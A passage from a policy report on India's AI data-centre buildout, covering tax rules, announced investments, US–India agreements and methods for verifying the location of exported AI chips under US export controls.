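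The August act also supports India's other possible role as a transit country for hardware. PRS Legislative Research's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* explains that the act extends an exemption for foreign companies that supply equipment to Indian contract manufacturers of electronics until 2040–41. It adds another for foreign companies that store components for those manufacturers in customs-bonded warehouses. The goods covered include servers. If the policy succeeds, factories in India will assemble AI servers for foreign buyers, as factories in Malaysia do, and many more advanced chips will enter India for re-export.

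### One sale abroad and one at home

Suppose an American cloud company has a subsidiary that runs a data centre in Mumbai. A customer in Germany pays the American company $100 million for computing, and the subsidiary spends $60 million providing it.

The subsidiary has to charge its parent a realistic price, because otherwise the group could shift all its profit out of India. Tax authorities often dispute such prices, so India offers a "safe harbour", a profit margin that officials will accept without argument. For data-centre services it is 15% of operating expenses, under the Income Tax Department's *Safe harbour for eligible international transactions* (2026). It applies to transactions of any size, whereas the safe harbour for IT services covers only those up to 20 billion rupees. At the 15% margin, the subsidiary charges $69 million and pays Indian tax on a profit of $9 million. The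 parent keeps the other $31 million, less its own costs, free of Indian tax.

Now suppose the customer is an Indian bank. It pays $100 million to an Indian reseller, which buys the computing from the American company for $92 million and spends $3 million on sales and support. The reseller pays tax on its $5 million profit, and the subsidiary again pays tax on $9 million.

| | Customer in Germany | Customer in India |
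|---|---|---|
| Data-centre subsidiary's taxable profit | $9 million | $9 million |
| Reseller's taxable profit | none | $5 million |
| American company's margin | $31 million, exempt | $23 million, probably exempt |
| Indian tax, at about 25% | $2.3 million | $3.5 million |

Lawyers disagree about the $23 million. The article in Bloomberg Government says the exemption doesn't cover services for Indian customers. India Briefing's *Budget 2026 Explainer* says the foreign company's income from those services is untaxed if it sells them only through a reseller. The second reading fits the statute better, because there would be little reason to require a reseller if the exemption didn't cover Indian sales anyway. Vasudevan and colleagues think this reading is defensible for companies that resell computing or storage, but less so for a video service that merely keeps its films on Indian servers.

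Indian cloud companies get no exemption. If one sold the same computing to the same German customer, it would pay Indian tax on its whole profit. The American company may owe tax at home on its $31 million, which would reduce its advantage. Still, it is odd for a policy meant to build an Indian export industry to tax Indian exporters more heavily than foreign ones.

### The legal owner of the chips

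To qualify for the exemption, the foreign company must not own any of the data centre's resources. This condition matters for export controls because it affects who holds the chips. The original bill counts servers among the means a data centre uses to provide its services, so a foreign company that puts its own Nvidia racks into a rented hall in Chennai may lose the exemption. Vasudevan and colleagues point out that the law doesn't define "own" and "operate" for such arrangements, and the August act didn't change the ownership condition.

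The safest arrangement for Microsoft or Google is to have an Indian subsidiary own or lease the servers and charge the parent cost plus 15%. Business Today (2026) reports that the government has confirmed that the foreign company gets the same treatment whether the Indian operator is independent or its own subsidiary. Official statistics could then count the chips as Indian-owned even though a company in Washington State or California decides who uses them. American export law applies based on the ultimate parent rather than the subsidiary, which benefits the group in this case.

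### What is running and what companies have only announced

*Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), an explainer from the government's Press Information Bureau, put India's cloud data-centre capacity at around 1.28 gigawatts in February 2026. That includes ordinary servers for banks, shops and video as well as AI chips, and it is only a little more than the capacity of a single leading AI campus. The explainer forecasts four to five times as much by 2030, or 5.1 to 6.4 gigawatts.

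It also reports nearly $70 billion of data-centre investment under way and another $90 billion announced. At Bernstein's price of $35 billion per gigawatt, the first sum would pay for two gigawatts of AI computing and both together for about four and a half. The actual capacity will differ because some of the money is for ordinary cloud services, which need cheaper hardware.

Larger figures are for projects at earlier stages. *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026) cites an estimate by the broker ICICI Securities that India has over 10.5 gigawatts at the "land-banking stage", when a developer has secured a site but may not have a building or a customer. Filling those sites with AI hardware would cost about $370 billion, more than twice the total for the government's two categories.

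Investment announcements in IT services, driven by data centres, also rose to 4.5% of GDP in the year to September 2026, up from 0.8% a year earlier, according to findings by the bank Nomura reported in Business Standard's *India's data centre boom lifts IT investments, but challenges persist* (2026). That is about $180 billion in an economy of around $4 trillion. Part of the rise came from higher cost estimates rather than new projects.

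The clearest count of AI chips comes from the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that gives Indian start-ups, researchers and public bodies cheap access to computing. Its pool had grown to about 38,000 chips by February 2026, when the government said it would add 20,000 more. Indian cloud companies own most of the hardware, and the government subsidises its use, so users pay an average of about 65 rupees (70 cents) an hour. Even the enlarged pool would have less than a seventh as many chips as a one-gigawatt campus. In five months of 2024, the drug company Shreya sent Russia about a fifth as many chips as the pool held in early 2026.

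The table shows the main commercial projects as the companies themselves described them up to February 2026.

| Project | Plan | Stage in February 2026 | Who would control the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion over 2026–2029 | Older sites running, large new site in Hyderabad under construction | Microsoft |
| Amazon | $35 billion by 2030, for all its Indian businesses | Mumbai and Hyderabad running, expansion planned | Amazon |
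| Google, Visakhapatnam | $15 billion over five years for a gigawatt-scale campus | Announced | Google |
| Reliance, Jamnagar | Several gigawatts, with the first 120 megawatts due in late 2026 | Under construction | Reliance and its tenants |
| Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), for OpenAI | 100 megawatts, with an option for a gigawatt | Announced | Probably OpenAI or a supplier |
| Yotta, near Delhi | About 20,700 Nvidia B300 chips, due in August 2026 | Announced, with chips to come | Yotta |
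| Adani | $100 billion by 2035 | Mostly announced | Mainly its tenants |

Adding these sums would count some buildings twice, because Adani is a partner in Google's campus. ICICI Securities puts the commitments of Google, Microsoft and Amazon at $80.5 billion, but their pledges in the table total $67.5 billion. Amazon's pledge covers warehouses and deliveries as well as data centres.

Reliance and Yotta set themselves deadlines in 2026, so they will be the first to show whether Indian companies can deliver on time. If Yotta's chips are about as powerful as B200s, its cluster would be equivalent to roughly 47,000 H100s. It would be one of the largest in India, but only about half the size of the world's largest cluster in September 2024.

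The American companies will use their chips for their own services and for cloud customers, both in India and abroad. OpenAI has a very large number of Indian users, and serving them from nearby data centres can shorten response times and keep their data in the country. Much of the new capacity may therefore serve India itself, which would be useful to the country but would not make it a hub for exporting compute.

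### What Washington has promised

India and the United States reached three agreements that concern AI hardware in February 2026. The most specific is a joint statement setting out a framework for an interim trade agreement. In it, the two countries say they "will significantly increase trade in technology products, including Graphics Processing Units (GPUs)". India also said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods, including technology products, over five years. These passages look at least as much like an Indian promise to buy as an American promise to supply. The statement also mentions cooperation on export controls, but describes no inspections or reporting duties.

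The second agreement is Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on the supply chain for AI. Other countries signed it in December 2025, and India joined two months later, on the last day of its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Indian newspapers presented it as a semiconductor agreement, but Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, counts seven mentions of "artificial intelligence" in the text and one of "semiconductors". He reads the declaration as a way to spread American AI technology and contain China's.

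One aim of the declaration is "to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack of technological advancements". This reverses the approach of the AI Diffusion Rule, which put India in the middle tier. Bhandari notes that no licence requirement accompanies the declaration so far, but says the finer details are still to be worked out. The declaration doesn't define what a trusted partner is entitled to, and no Indian company could use it to demand a delivery from Nvidia.

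The India–US AI Opportunity Partnership, a bilateral addition to Pax Silica, came out on the same day. In it, the two governments favour light regulation of AI, more investment in data centres and cooperation on access to processors. Like the other two, it gives no chip quantities or delivery dates, and it doesn't exempt India from future licence requirements. It also doesn't require India to track imported chips.

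Such a declaration gives little protection. Singapore was one of the first countries to sign Pax Silica, yet eleven months later BIS put it on the list of countries that need licences for advanced chips. India's agreements are evidence of goodwill and may have helped to keep it off the list, but the next administration, or this one after a smuggling scandal, could add India without breaking any of them.

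The AI Diffusion Rule set clearer terms by offering a larger quota in return for a security agreement. India now has no quota and no such security obligations, so its companies have more freedom this year but less certainty about 2030.

### What could slow the plan

The most immediate problem is getting several hundred megawatts of reliable electricity to one place on time. India has more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity, so even six gigawatts of data centres would be a small addition. ICICI Securities lists delays in power connections among the main risks, and Nomura warns that power and water could hold back announced projects. Speed was also India's weak point in the Carnegie comparison of countries.

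ICICI Securities expects data centres' water consumption to more than double by 2030. Operators can use cooling systems that evaporate less water, but these generally need more electricity, so a site short of both water and power has no easy solution. Business Standard's *Govt assuages concerns over impact on water supplies amid data centre surge* (2026) reported that the government tried to calm fears about local supplies in September 2026. Khan (2026) argues in *Modi Govt's Push for Data Centres* that the industry must remain accountable to society and the environment. Local opposition could matter more in India than in the Gulf, since farmers near a site vote and can go to court.

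Selling computing abroad also requires undersea cables. Most of India's come ashore at Mumbai and Chennai, and Google plans a new landing point at Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. A slow connection matters little to a company that trains a model in India, but it can delay a service that answers users in Europe. In September 2025, damage to cables in the Red Sea slowed traffic between Asia and Europe, including traffic on Microsoft's cloud.

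American companies such as Microsoft and Google can pay for construction from their own profits, while most Indian operators have to borrow against future rent. That rent has become less certain since November, when Southeast Asian data centres began offering American customers their B300s, the same type of chip that Yotta had ordered. An Indian operator with a long contract is fairly safe from this competition, but one that planned to rent out its servers by the month could see prices fall before they arrive.

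Replacing the hardware may be harder than buying it the first time. The tax holiday lasts about twenty years, but AI chips become outdated in about five, so a data centre that opens in 2027 will need three or four new generations of chips before 2047. India can guarantee the tax treatment for the whole period, but it depends on Washington for access to the chips, and Washington has not guaranteed that BIS will allow them.

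The risk is greater for Indian companies than for American ones. If BIS added India to the list in its November 2026 rule, Reliance and Yotta would have to apply for licences, while Amazon, as an American company, could continue equipping its Hyderabad site. Washington could therefore most easily stop the projects that do most to give India its own computing power.

### India's wish to keep its choices open

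India has good reason to take this dependence seriously. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara, which was operating lawfully in India. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi, but Indian officials had seen how quickly a foreign supplier could cut off a large Indian business.

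Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against a crippling dependence on American technology. He thinks if India excluded Chinese companies from its AI supply chain, it would do so for its own reasons rather than at Washington's request, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment. He also expects some Indian companies to prefer cheap Chinese hardware to the domestic equipment their government favours.

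India has few alternatives to American suppliers for advanced chips. Bhandari notes that India's processing power comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Google's TPUs. Using both protects India if one company runs short, but not if the US government restricts exports, since American law covers both. Huawei has too few chips even for China, and India would be reluctant to rely on them.

India is a long way from producing its own AI chips. The 2026–27 budget allocated 10 billion rupees, a little over $100 million, to the second phase of the India Semiconductor Mission, which is meant to develop chipmaking equipment, materials and design. That is about 0.3% of the cost of a one-gigawatt campus. India is stronger in simpler equipment. Bhandari says Indian companies are among the world's ten largest suppliers of backup power systems and switchgear for big data centres, so they could earn money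 from the data-centre boom wherever the chips come from.

India can hedge more successfully with its customers than with its suppliers. It can rent computing to American, Japanese, European and Gulf companies at once, and it can insist that some capacity go to Indian users. It can't easily rent to Chinese companies, partly because it is suspicious of them and partly because of new American limits on renting to them.

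### Whether hosting gives India capability of its own

A country has its own frontier capability if it can decide to train a leading model and then do it. Google's campus in Visakhapatnam would not give India that ability. Google would choose the customers, and an Indian start-up would pay for access much as it would at a Google data centre in Singapore. The Indian government could seize the building in an emergency, but it would lose Google's software support and spare parts, and probably its future supply of chips.

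India itself controls far less computing. The IndiaAI Mission allotted 4,096 H100s for six months to Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up that later released a model with 105 billion parameters. At 40% of their theoretical speed, those chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, about a twentieth of the total for the largest training run on Epoch AI's list. That is enough to train a useful model in Indian languages, and perhaps to do more as training methods improve, but other developers have the same methods and many more chips.

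Foreign-owned campuses would mainly bring India income, and less of it than the headline investments suggest. In Epoch AI's model, a campus with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year. If an Indian subsidiary could count all of that as operating expense, a 15% margin would give it a taxable profit of about $1.3 billion, and India would collect roughly $320 million in tax. Indian power companies would receive about $590 million at the model's electricity price. Builders and landowners would also earn some money, but most of the rest would go abroad to pay for chips. There would be few permanent jobs, since even a very large data centre needs only hundreds of staff to run it, or at most a few thousand.

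The case for hosting is stronger over the long term. Engineers who have run a cluster of 100,000 chips for Microsoft can later do so for Reliance. New power lines and cables will outlast the first tenants. Indian developers could also rent large amounts of computing at short notice, under Indian law, which they can't do today. Without any of this, a country would find it much harder to use chips if they became available.

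Hosting should also bring India some bargaining power. Once Google has spent $15 billion in Andhra Pradesh, it will have a strong interest in good relations between India and the United States. But a licence requirement for India would hurt Indian operators more than Google, so American companies might not lobby very hard against it.

India could build more AI capability of its own by asking for part of the rent in computing. Lok Sabha's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026) requires a data centre to satisfy "such other conditions as may be prescribed", which might allow a rule that reserves a small share of each site for Indian researchers and start-ups. Five per cent of a one-gigawatt campus would be more than 20,000 Blackwell chips, comparable in computing power to the whole IndiaAI pool of early 2026. Nasscom would object, since it wanted to keep this kind of condition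 out of the tax law, and some investors might go elsewhere. India would have the most leverage before the companies finish deciding where to build.

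## Checking where chips are and who uses them

The United States would have less reason to put India on its licence list if it could check what happens to the chips India imports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten methods that the United States could put in place within about a year. Three get the top rating for effectiveness, and all three check where the chips are: visiting the data centre, asking the owner to return a randomly chosen chip, and estimating a chip's location from signal delay. No method for checking who uses a chip, or what for, rates above medium, so the available methods work better against illegal re-export than against illegal renting.

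| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer and ownership screening | Links to a restricted company before the sale | Later changes, and front companies with clean records | Seller |
| US end-use visit | Missing or fake hardware on the day | Chips that leave afterwards, and remote customers | US taxpayers |
| Exporters' reports | Odd orders and suspected diversion | Whatever the exporter doesn't know or hides | Exporter |
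| Approved data-centre status | Changes in stock and customers | False reports between inspections | Data centre, and US taxpayers |
| Hub country's export permit | Declared shipments abroad | Mislabelled goods and domestic sales | Exporter, and the hub's taxpayers |
| Signal-delay check | Whether a running chip is near its approved site | Chips in storage, and who is using them | Chipmaker and data centre |

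### Screening buyers and following the paperwork

Sellers can use specialised software to search company filings for a buyer's links to restricted firms. This can reveal that a Singapore subsidiary has a Chinese parent, if a public register shows the connection. Sellers can also compare the buyer's stated use with its normal business. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this second check as low, presumably because a buyer can easily invent a plausible project. But it would at least have raised questions about a drug company that wanted a thousand AI servers.

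The companies best able to screen customers often never deal with the final one. Nvidia and the server makers sell partly through a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, which usually sell to many more small resellers. Nvidia isn't liable for what a reseller does unless Nvidia has "knowledge", in the broad legal sense, that the reseller intends to divert the chips.

An auditor could trace a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse records. But foreign resellers may refuse to share their records, and smugglers can forge documents, so Avellar and Grunewald expect this to catch only smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. They also propose that independent auditors check how well sellers screen their customers. BIS would first have to set up a system to accredit the auditors.

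### Visiting the data centre

An inspector can check for missing chips by examining a random sample. Suppose a data centre should have 8,000 chips but has secretly sold 800. If the inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random from the full list and asks to see those chips, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them is missing. If the data centre has sold only 80, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would have to ask for about 300 chips to raise it to 95%.

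This works only if the inspector has a reliable list of the chips that should be in the building now. BIS has shipment records, but they only show what sellers have sent over time. Its ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs.

Inspectors also have to make sure the chips are real. In the Super Micro case, the replica servers allegedly carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check people's credentials, look for tampered labels and confirm that the equipment runs.

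An owner asked to send back a particular chip at short notice would find it harder to cheat, because testing would expose a replica. The owner could not use the chip while it was away. Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but an operator can stage them or fake the footage with AI.

BIS can visit only a small fraction of sites. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, including one in New Delhi, and they were responsible for all controlled goods, not only chips. About 28% of AI compute since 2022 has gone outside the United States. If the same share of Nvidia's expected 2026 output goes abroad, that would be more than 1.6 million chips, or nearly 140,000 for each officer.

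BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal year 2025. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald say this would not fully close the gap in resources. By comparison, prosecutors have charged eleven people since November 2025 in cases involving about $974 million of diverted hardware, according to Dennis.

### Reports and approved data centres

Companies that export chips from the United States file the details electronically before shipment, and BIS can search those filings. But a server shipped from a Malaysian factory to Mumbai needs no such filing, and if the sale needs no licence either, BIS may never hear of it. The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. That would help only when an honest exporter notices something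 wrong.

The most thorough reporting system is for data centres that BIS has approved in advance. BIS created the Data Center Validated End User status in October 2024 for countries that need a chip licence but are not under a US arms embargo. An approved data centre can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) requires it to accept on-site reviews by US officials and report twice a year. The reports can cover its stock of chips, how it uses them and who its customers are. It may not pass the chips to another company in the same country under this authorisation. A company can't get the status unless its government also gives Washington assurances about safe and secure use.

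This is one of the few systems that check both the chips and the customers. It is weakest between reports and inspections, when an operator could hide a customer behind a reseller or lie.

An Indian data centre has little reason to apply for the status now, because ordinary sales to India need no licence. If BIS added India to the list, Indian operators might want the status quickly, and the Indian government would have to decide what assurances it was willing to give. India has some experience with this kind of arrangement, because BIS's older, more general programme for trusted buyers already covered the country.

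### Estimating location from signal delay

Software can estimate where a chip is by timing its replies to "landmark" servers in known places. The check has three steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back.
3. The landmark verifies the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The random number stops the operator from preparing a reply in advance, and the signature shows which chip replied. If the operator has moved the chip to China and forwards the signals there, the extra distance delays the reply.

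Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 200*t* km there and back, so:

maximum distance from the landmark = 100 × *t* km

A chip that replies to a landmark server in Mumbai within 3 milliseconds is no more than 300 km away. Hong Kong is about 4,300 km from Mumbai, so a reply from there would take at least 43 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious inspector would allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100. That would still place the chip within 450 km of Mumbai.

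Cables don't run straight, and routers and the chip itself take time to respond. These delays can only make the chip look farther away, so it is usually much closer than the maximum distance the reply time allows. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a dishonest operator can also add delay but cannot remove it. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away. A 15-millisecond reply to Mumbai could come from a chip in Mumbai or in Karachi.

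The landmarks therefore need to be close to where the chips should be. In the same paper's tests, the method could place a B200 within 79 km where there were many landmarks, but an older V100 only within 298 km because the nearest honest landmark was farther away. Combining the distances from several landmarks narrows the area. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. It also quotes a former Intel firmware engineer who thinks Nvidia could update its chips without much work.

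Location verification has a median accuracy of about 60 miles (100 km), according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. Researchers at Georgetown University put the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either is enough to tell Mumbai from Shenzhen or Moscow, but not always a data centre in southern Johor from one across the water in Singapore.

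A chip can reply only when it has power and a connection. The method is therefore of little use for tracking chips in transit or in a warehouse, when smugglers would normally move them. An operator can also block the signals. Officials can still treat a missing reply as grounds for a visit, but some missing replies will have innocent causes, such as a broken network or a data centre the owner deliberately keeps offline.

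The method also cannot identify a remote customer, because the timed signal travels between the landmark and the chip, separately from the customer's data. A chip in Mumbai gives the same reply whether the person using it is in Bengaluru or Beijing. Only the operator's contracts, payments and account records can show who that person works for, and even these may name only a reseller.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power a cloud company gives each customer. Such an audit would help enforce the limit on renting to Chinese companies, but they rate it only moderately effective, and operators would have to open confidential records.

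### Nvidia's new requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 2% of the AI chips it sold in 2025 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate.

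Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service for keeping data centres running well. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the operator installs a small program on each server to send data on temperature, power, faults and use to Nvidia's cloud service. On newer chips, the program also collects signed evidence that the chip is genuine and its settings are intact. Nvidia runs these integrity checks daily or on request and doesn't charge for the service. The introduction does not explain how the tool estimates location.

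The signed checks work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor H100s and H200s, but it gives weaker evidence that they are genuine. This limit is specific to Nvidia's service. Researchers have shown that the signal-delay method can work on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date, list of chips or penalty for refusing. Nvidia could refuse to supply a neocloud that switched the software off. The requirement would probably cover Indian companies such as Yotta that rent out GPUs. It would not have covered Shreya, a drug company, or the trading companies that bought Shreya's servers. Smugglers who now pose as neoclouds may pose as other kinds of business instead.

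### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would turn location checks from a company policy into a legal duty. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Secretary one year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to provide, as far as practicable, a reliable way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

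The bill would let the Secretary choose regular on-site audits instead of signal-delay checks. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also have allowed American companies to certify that they still controlled their chips. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Her objection is fair, since an operator who knows the audit date can borrow chips to replace any that are missing. She also thinks a year is too long, although the Secretary could act sooner.

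The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia's representatives had told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing. Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable, though monitoring 100,000 chips for willing customers is easier than monitoring millions for unwilling ones.

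Congress is considering the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, which it almost always passes. The defence bill may also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over chip sales to China and other adversaries, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking machines. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, had also called for restrictions in the defence bill, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). On 8 December Bloomberg reported that the House text included all three acts and that Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and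 Match Acts* (2026). If they pass then, the one-year deadline for the chip security requirement would fall in late 2027 or soon after.

### What three hub governments check

Malaysia has the most specific rule. Since 14 July 2025 it has required a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin, or to transship or move them through the country. That October, Cotton (2025) praised Malaysian officials for cracking down on diversion and urged Washington to help them screen the owners of new data-centre companies. He also suggested faster customs clearance for chips with anti-diversion software, which would give honest importers a reason to accept the software.

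It is hard to tell how well Malaysia enforces the permits. Sixteen months after the rule began, the trade ministry was still asking customs whether imported chips had left the country, though a working permit system should have shown which ones left lawfully. Even a working system wouldn't show which chips smugglers had sent out under a false description, and the permits don't cover sales between two Malaysian companies.

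Singapore has relied more on prosecution. The fraud charges against Li Ming and others carry up to 20 years in prison. The government said in early 2025 that it had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export rules, but expected companies in Singapore to take account of them. Prosecution can deter future smuggling, but it usually comes long after the chips have left the country.

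Singapore's customs officers also see only part of the trade. Nvidia attributed nearly a fifth of its revenue in the year to January 2025 to customers billed in Singapore, but Singapore's government put physical deliveries there at less than 1%. Most of the hardware went straight to other countries, so officials would have to examine company records rather than cargo to find out what happened to it.

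India has no comparable permit rule for AI chips. An exporter needs an authorisation only if the hardware is on India's control list or if the exporter knows it is for weapons of mass destruction. One Indian company can generally sell a server to another without permission. Since November 2023, India has required import authorisations for servers, mainly to manage its dependence on foreign computers. These give officials a list of importers, but they would need to match it with export declarations to find out which servers had left the country.

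A permit requirement like Malaysia's would have given India a good chance of stopping the servers that went to Russia, because the exporter declared them under their real model name. Officials would have seen a request to send hundreds of AI servers to a little-known Moscow trader. They might still have approved it, since India doesn't apply the American sanctions. A permit system would help the United States only if India agreed to refuse some sales that its law now allows.

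### Objections to checking chips

Security is the most serious technical objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the mechanisms the act would require could give attackers a new way in. It compares the plan to the Clipper chip, a failed US scheme from the 1990s that would have let the government decrypt phone calls. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia has made a similar argument against remote "kill switches", saying there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor.

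A location check doesn't need access to the customer's data, so the comparison with the Clipper chip is weak. Still, new firmware can contain mistakes, and a database showing where thousands of valuable chips are would attract thieves and spies.

Supporters reply that the bill forbids kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a passage that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as kill switches or geofencing. This protects against an overreaching Commerce Department, but it doesn't stop a chipmaker from adding a kill switch or a later Congress from requiring one.

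Privacy depends on what the software collects. Nvidia says its program only reads information about the machines and can't change their settings, and it has published the code so that operators can check. But records of how hard each chip is working can reveal when a company is training a large model. A location check needs much less data, so BIS could ask only for a signed reply and its timing.

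Foreign governments may also object to an American company monitoring computers in their countries for American officials. An Indian defence laboratory, for example, would not want Nvidia to know when it was using its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to on-site audits as the alternative for data centres that stay offline, but a laboratory might object even more to a visit from a foreign inspector. The United States could accept inspections by Indian officials or by auditors whom both governments trust. Indian inspectors would have better access, but American officials would have to rely on them to report violations by Indian companies.

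The 2025 draft would also have favoured American companies, because only they and their subsidiaries could use the certification option. Amazon might have been able to certify its chips in Hyderabad, while Yotta would have needed audits or tracking software. A fairer rule would let any company with a good record certify its chips, with checks on a random sample.

Honest companies also object to the extra work. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American server company International Computer Concepts, complained of "vilifying an entire region" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). His customers in Malaysia had already passed background checks and now face more compliance checks. But he said his company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped get approval. Other sellers will probably feel the same way if officials grant licences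 faster to customers who accept the checks.

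## Do hubs strengthen or weaken the controls?

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released the rule that requires licences for advanced chips in five more countries. The same day it named 33 groups of companies that American officials will help to sell AI systems abroad (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*). The US is restricting chip exports because it fears that foreign data centres full of American chips will give China access to computing power, but it is also promoting sales because it hopes those data centres will win customers before China does.

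### The case for supplying hubs

A country that builds its data centres around Nvidia's chips also trains engineers on Nvidia's software, signs contracts with American cloud companies and orders replacement chips every few years, so switching later is expensive. *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that these relationships compound and that the rules built into the first system tend to outlast the first contract. William Kimmitt, who runs the Commerce Department's export promotion arm, the International Trade Administration, wants the world's next AI infrastructure to be built on American "technology, standards, and values".

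Dependence also gives Washington something to bargain with. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips to strike deals with "geopolitical swing states", and treating India, Israel and Poland better than the AI Diffusion Rule did. Some evidence suggests this leverage works. None of the Southeast Asian governments that responded to the November 2026 rule openly defied it, although it threatened billions of dollars of investment in their countries. They would have had less reason to avoid open defiance if they had no American chips to lose.

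Supporters also warn that countries refused American chips will buy Chinese ones. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argued that cutting American companies off from foreign markets gives Chinese chipmakers more customers and a stronger reason to innovate. The Trump administration gave a similar reason for scrapping the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Alibaba and Huawei already market "AI in a box", which combines Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and trained models, according to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025).

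This warning is weak for large data centres. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* concluded that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term. To match 100,000 Blackwell chips, or about 250,000 H100 equivalents, a hub would need more than a quarter of the output Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. The warning is stronger for a ministry or a bank that wants to run an existing model on a few dozen servers. Huawei can serve many such customers, and it sold telecoms networks in much the same way.

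### The American AI Exports Program

The main instrument for supplying partners is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. It helps companies sell a "full stack", meaning everything a customer needs to use AI. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) divides the stack into five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. Companies had to form a consortium, led by an American company, that could supply all five. No member or local partner may be based in China or another "country of concern", or have a majority owner from one.

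Consortia submitted 78 applications during the application window of 1 April to 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials said this exceeded expectations, but former Commerce officials had expected far more, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), which cites Politico. In November, the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). The department now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program.

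American officials will present the chosen packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". The consortia also get faster review of export licences and priority referrals to federal lenders, though selection does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer. The Export-Import Bank has been preparing loans, insurance and guarantees for foreign buyers of American AI, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Trump boosts US AI exports with EXIM financing plan* (2026).

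Faster licensing could matter a lot in Saudi Arabia or Malaysia, where most buyers of advanced chips need a licence, but it does almost nothing for an ordinary sale to India, where most don't. Cheaper loans would help Indian operators more, because many of them have to borrow against future rent.

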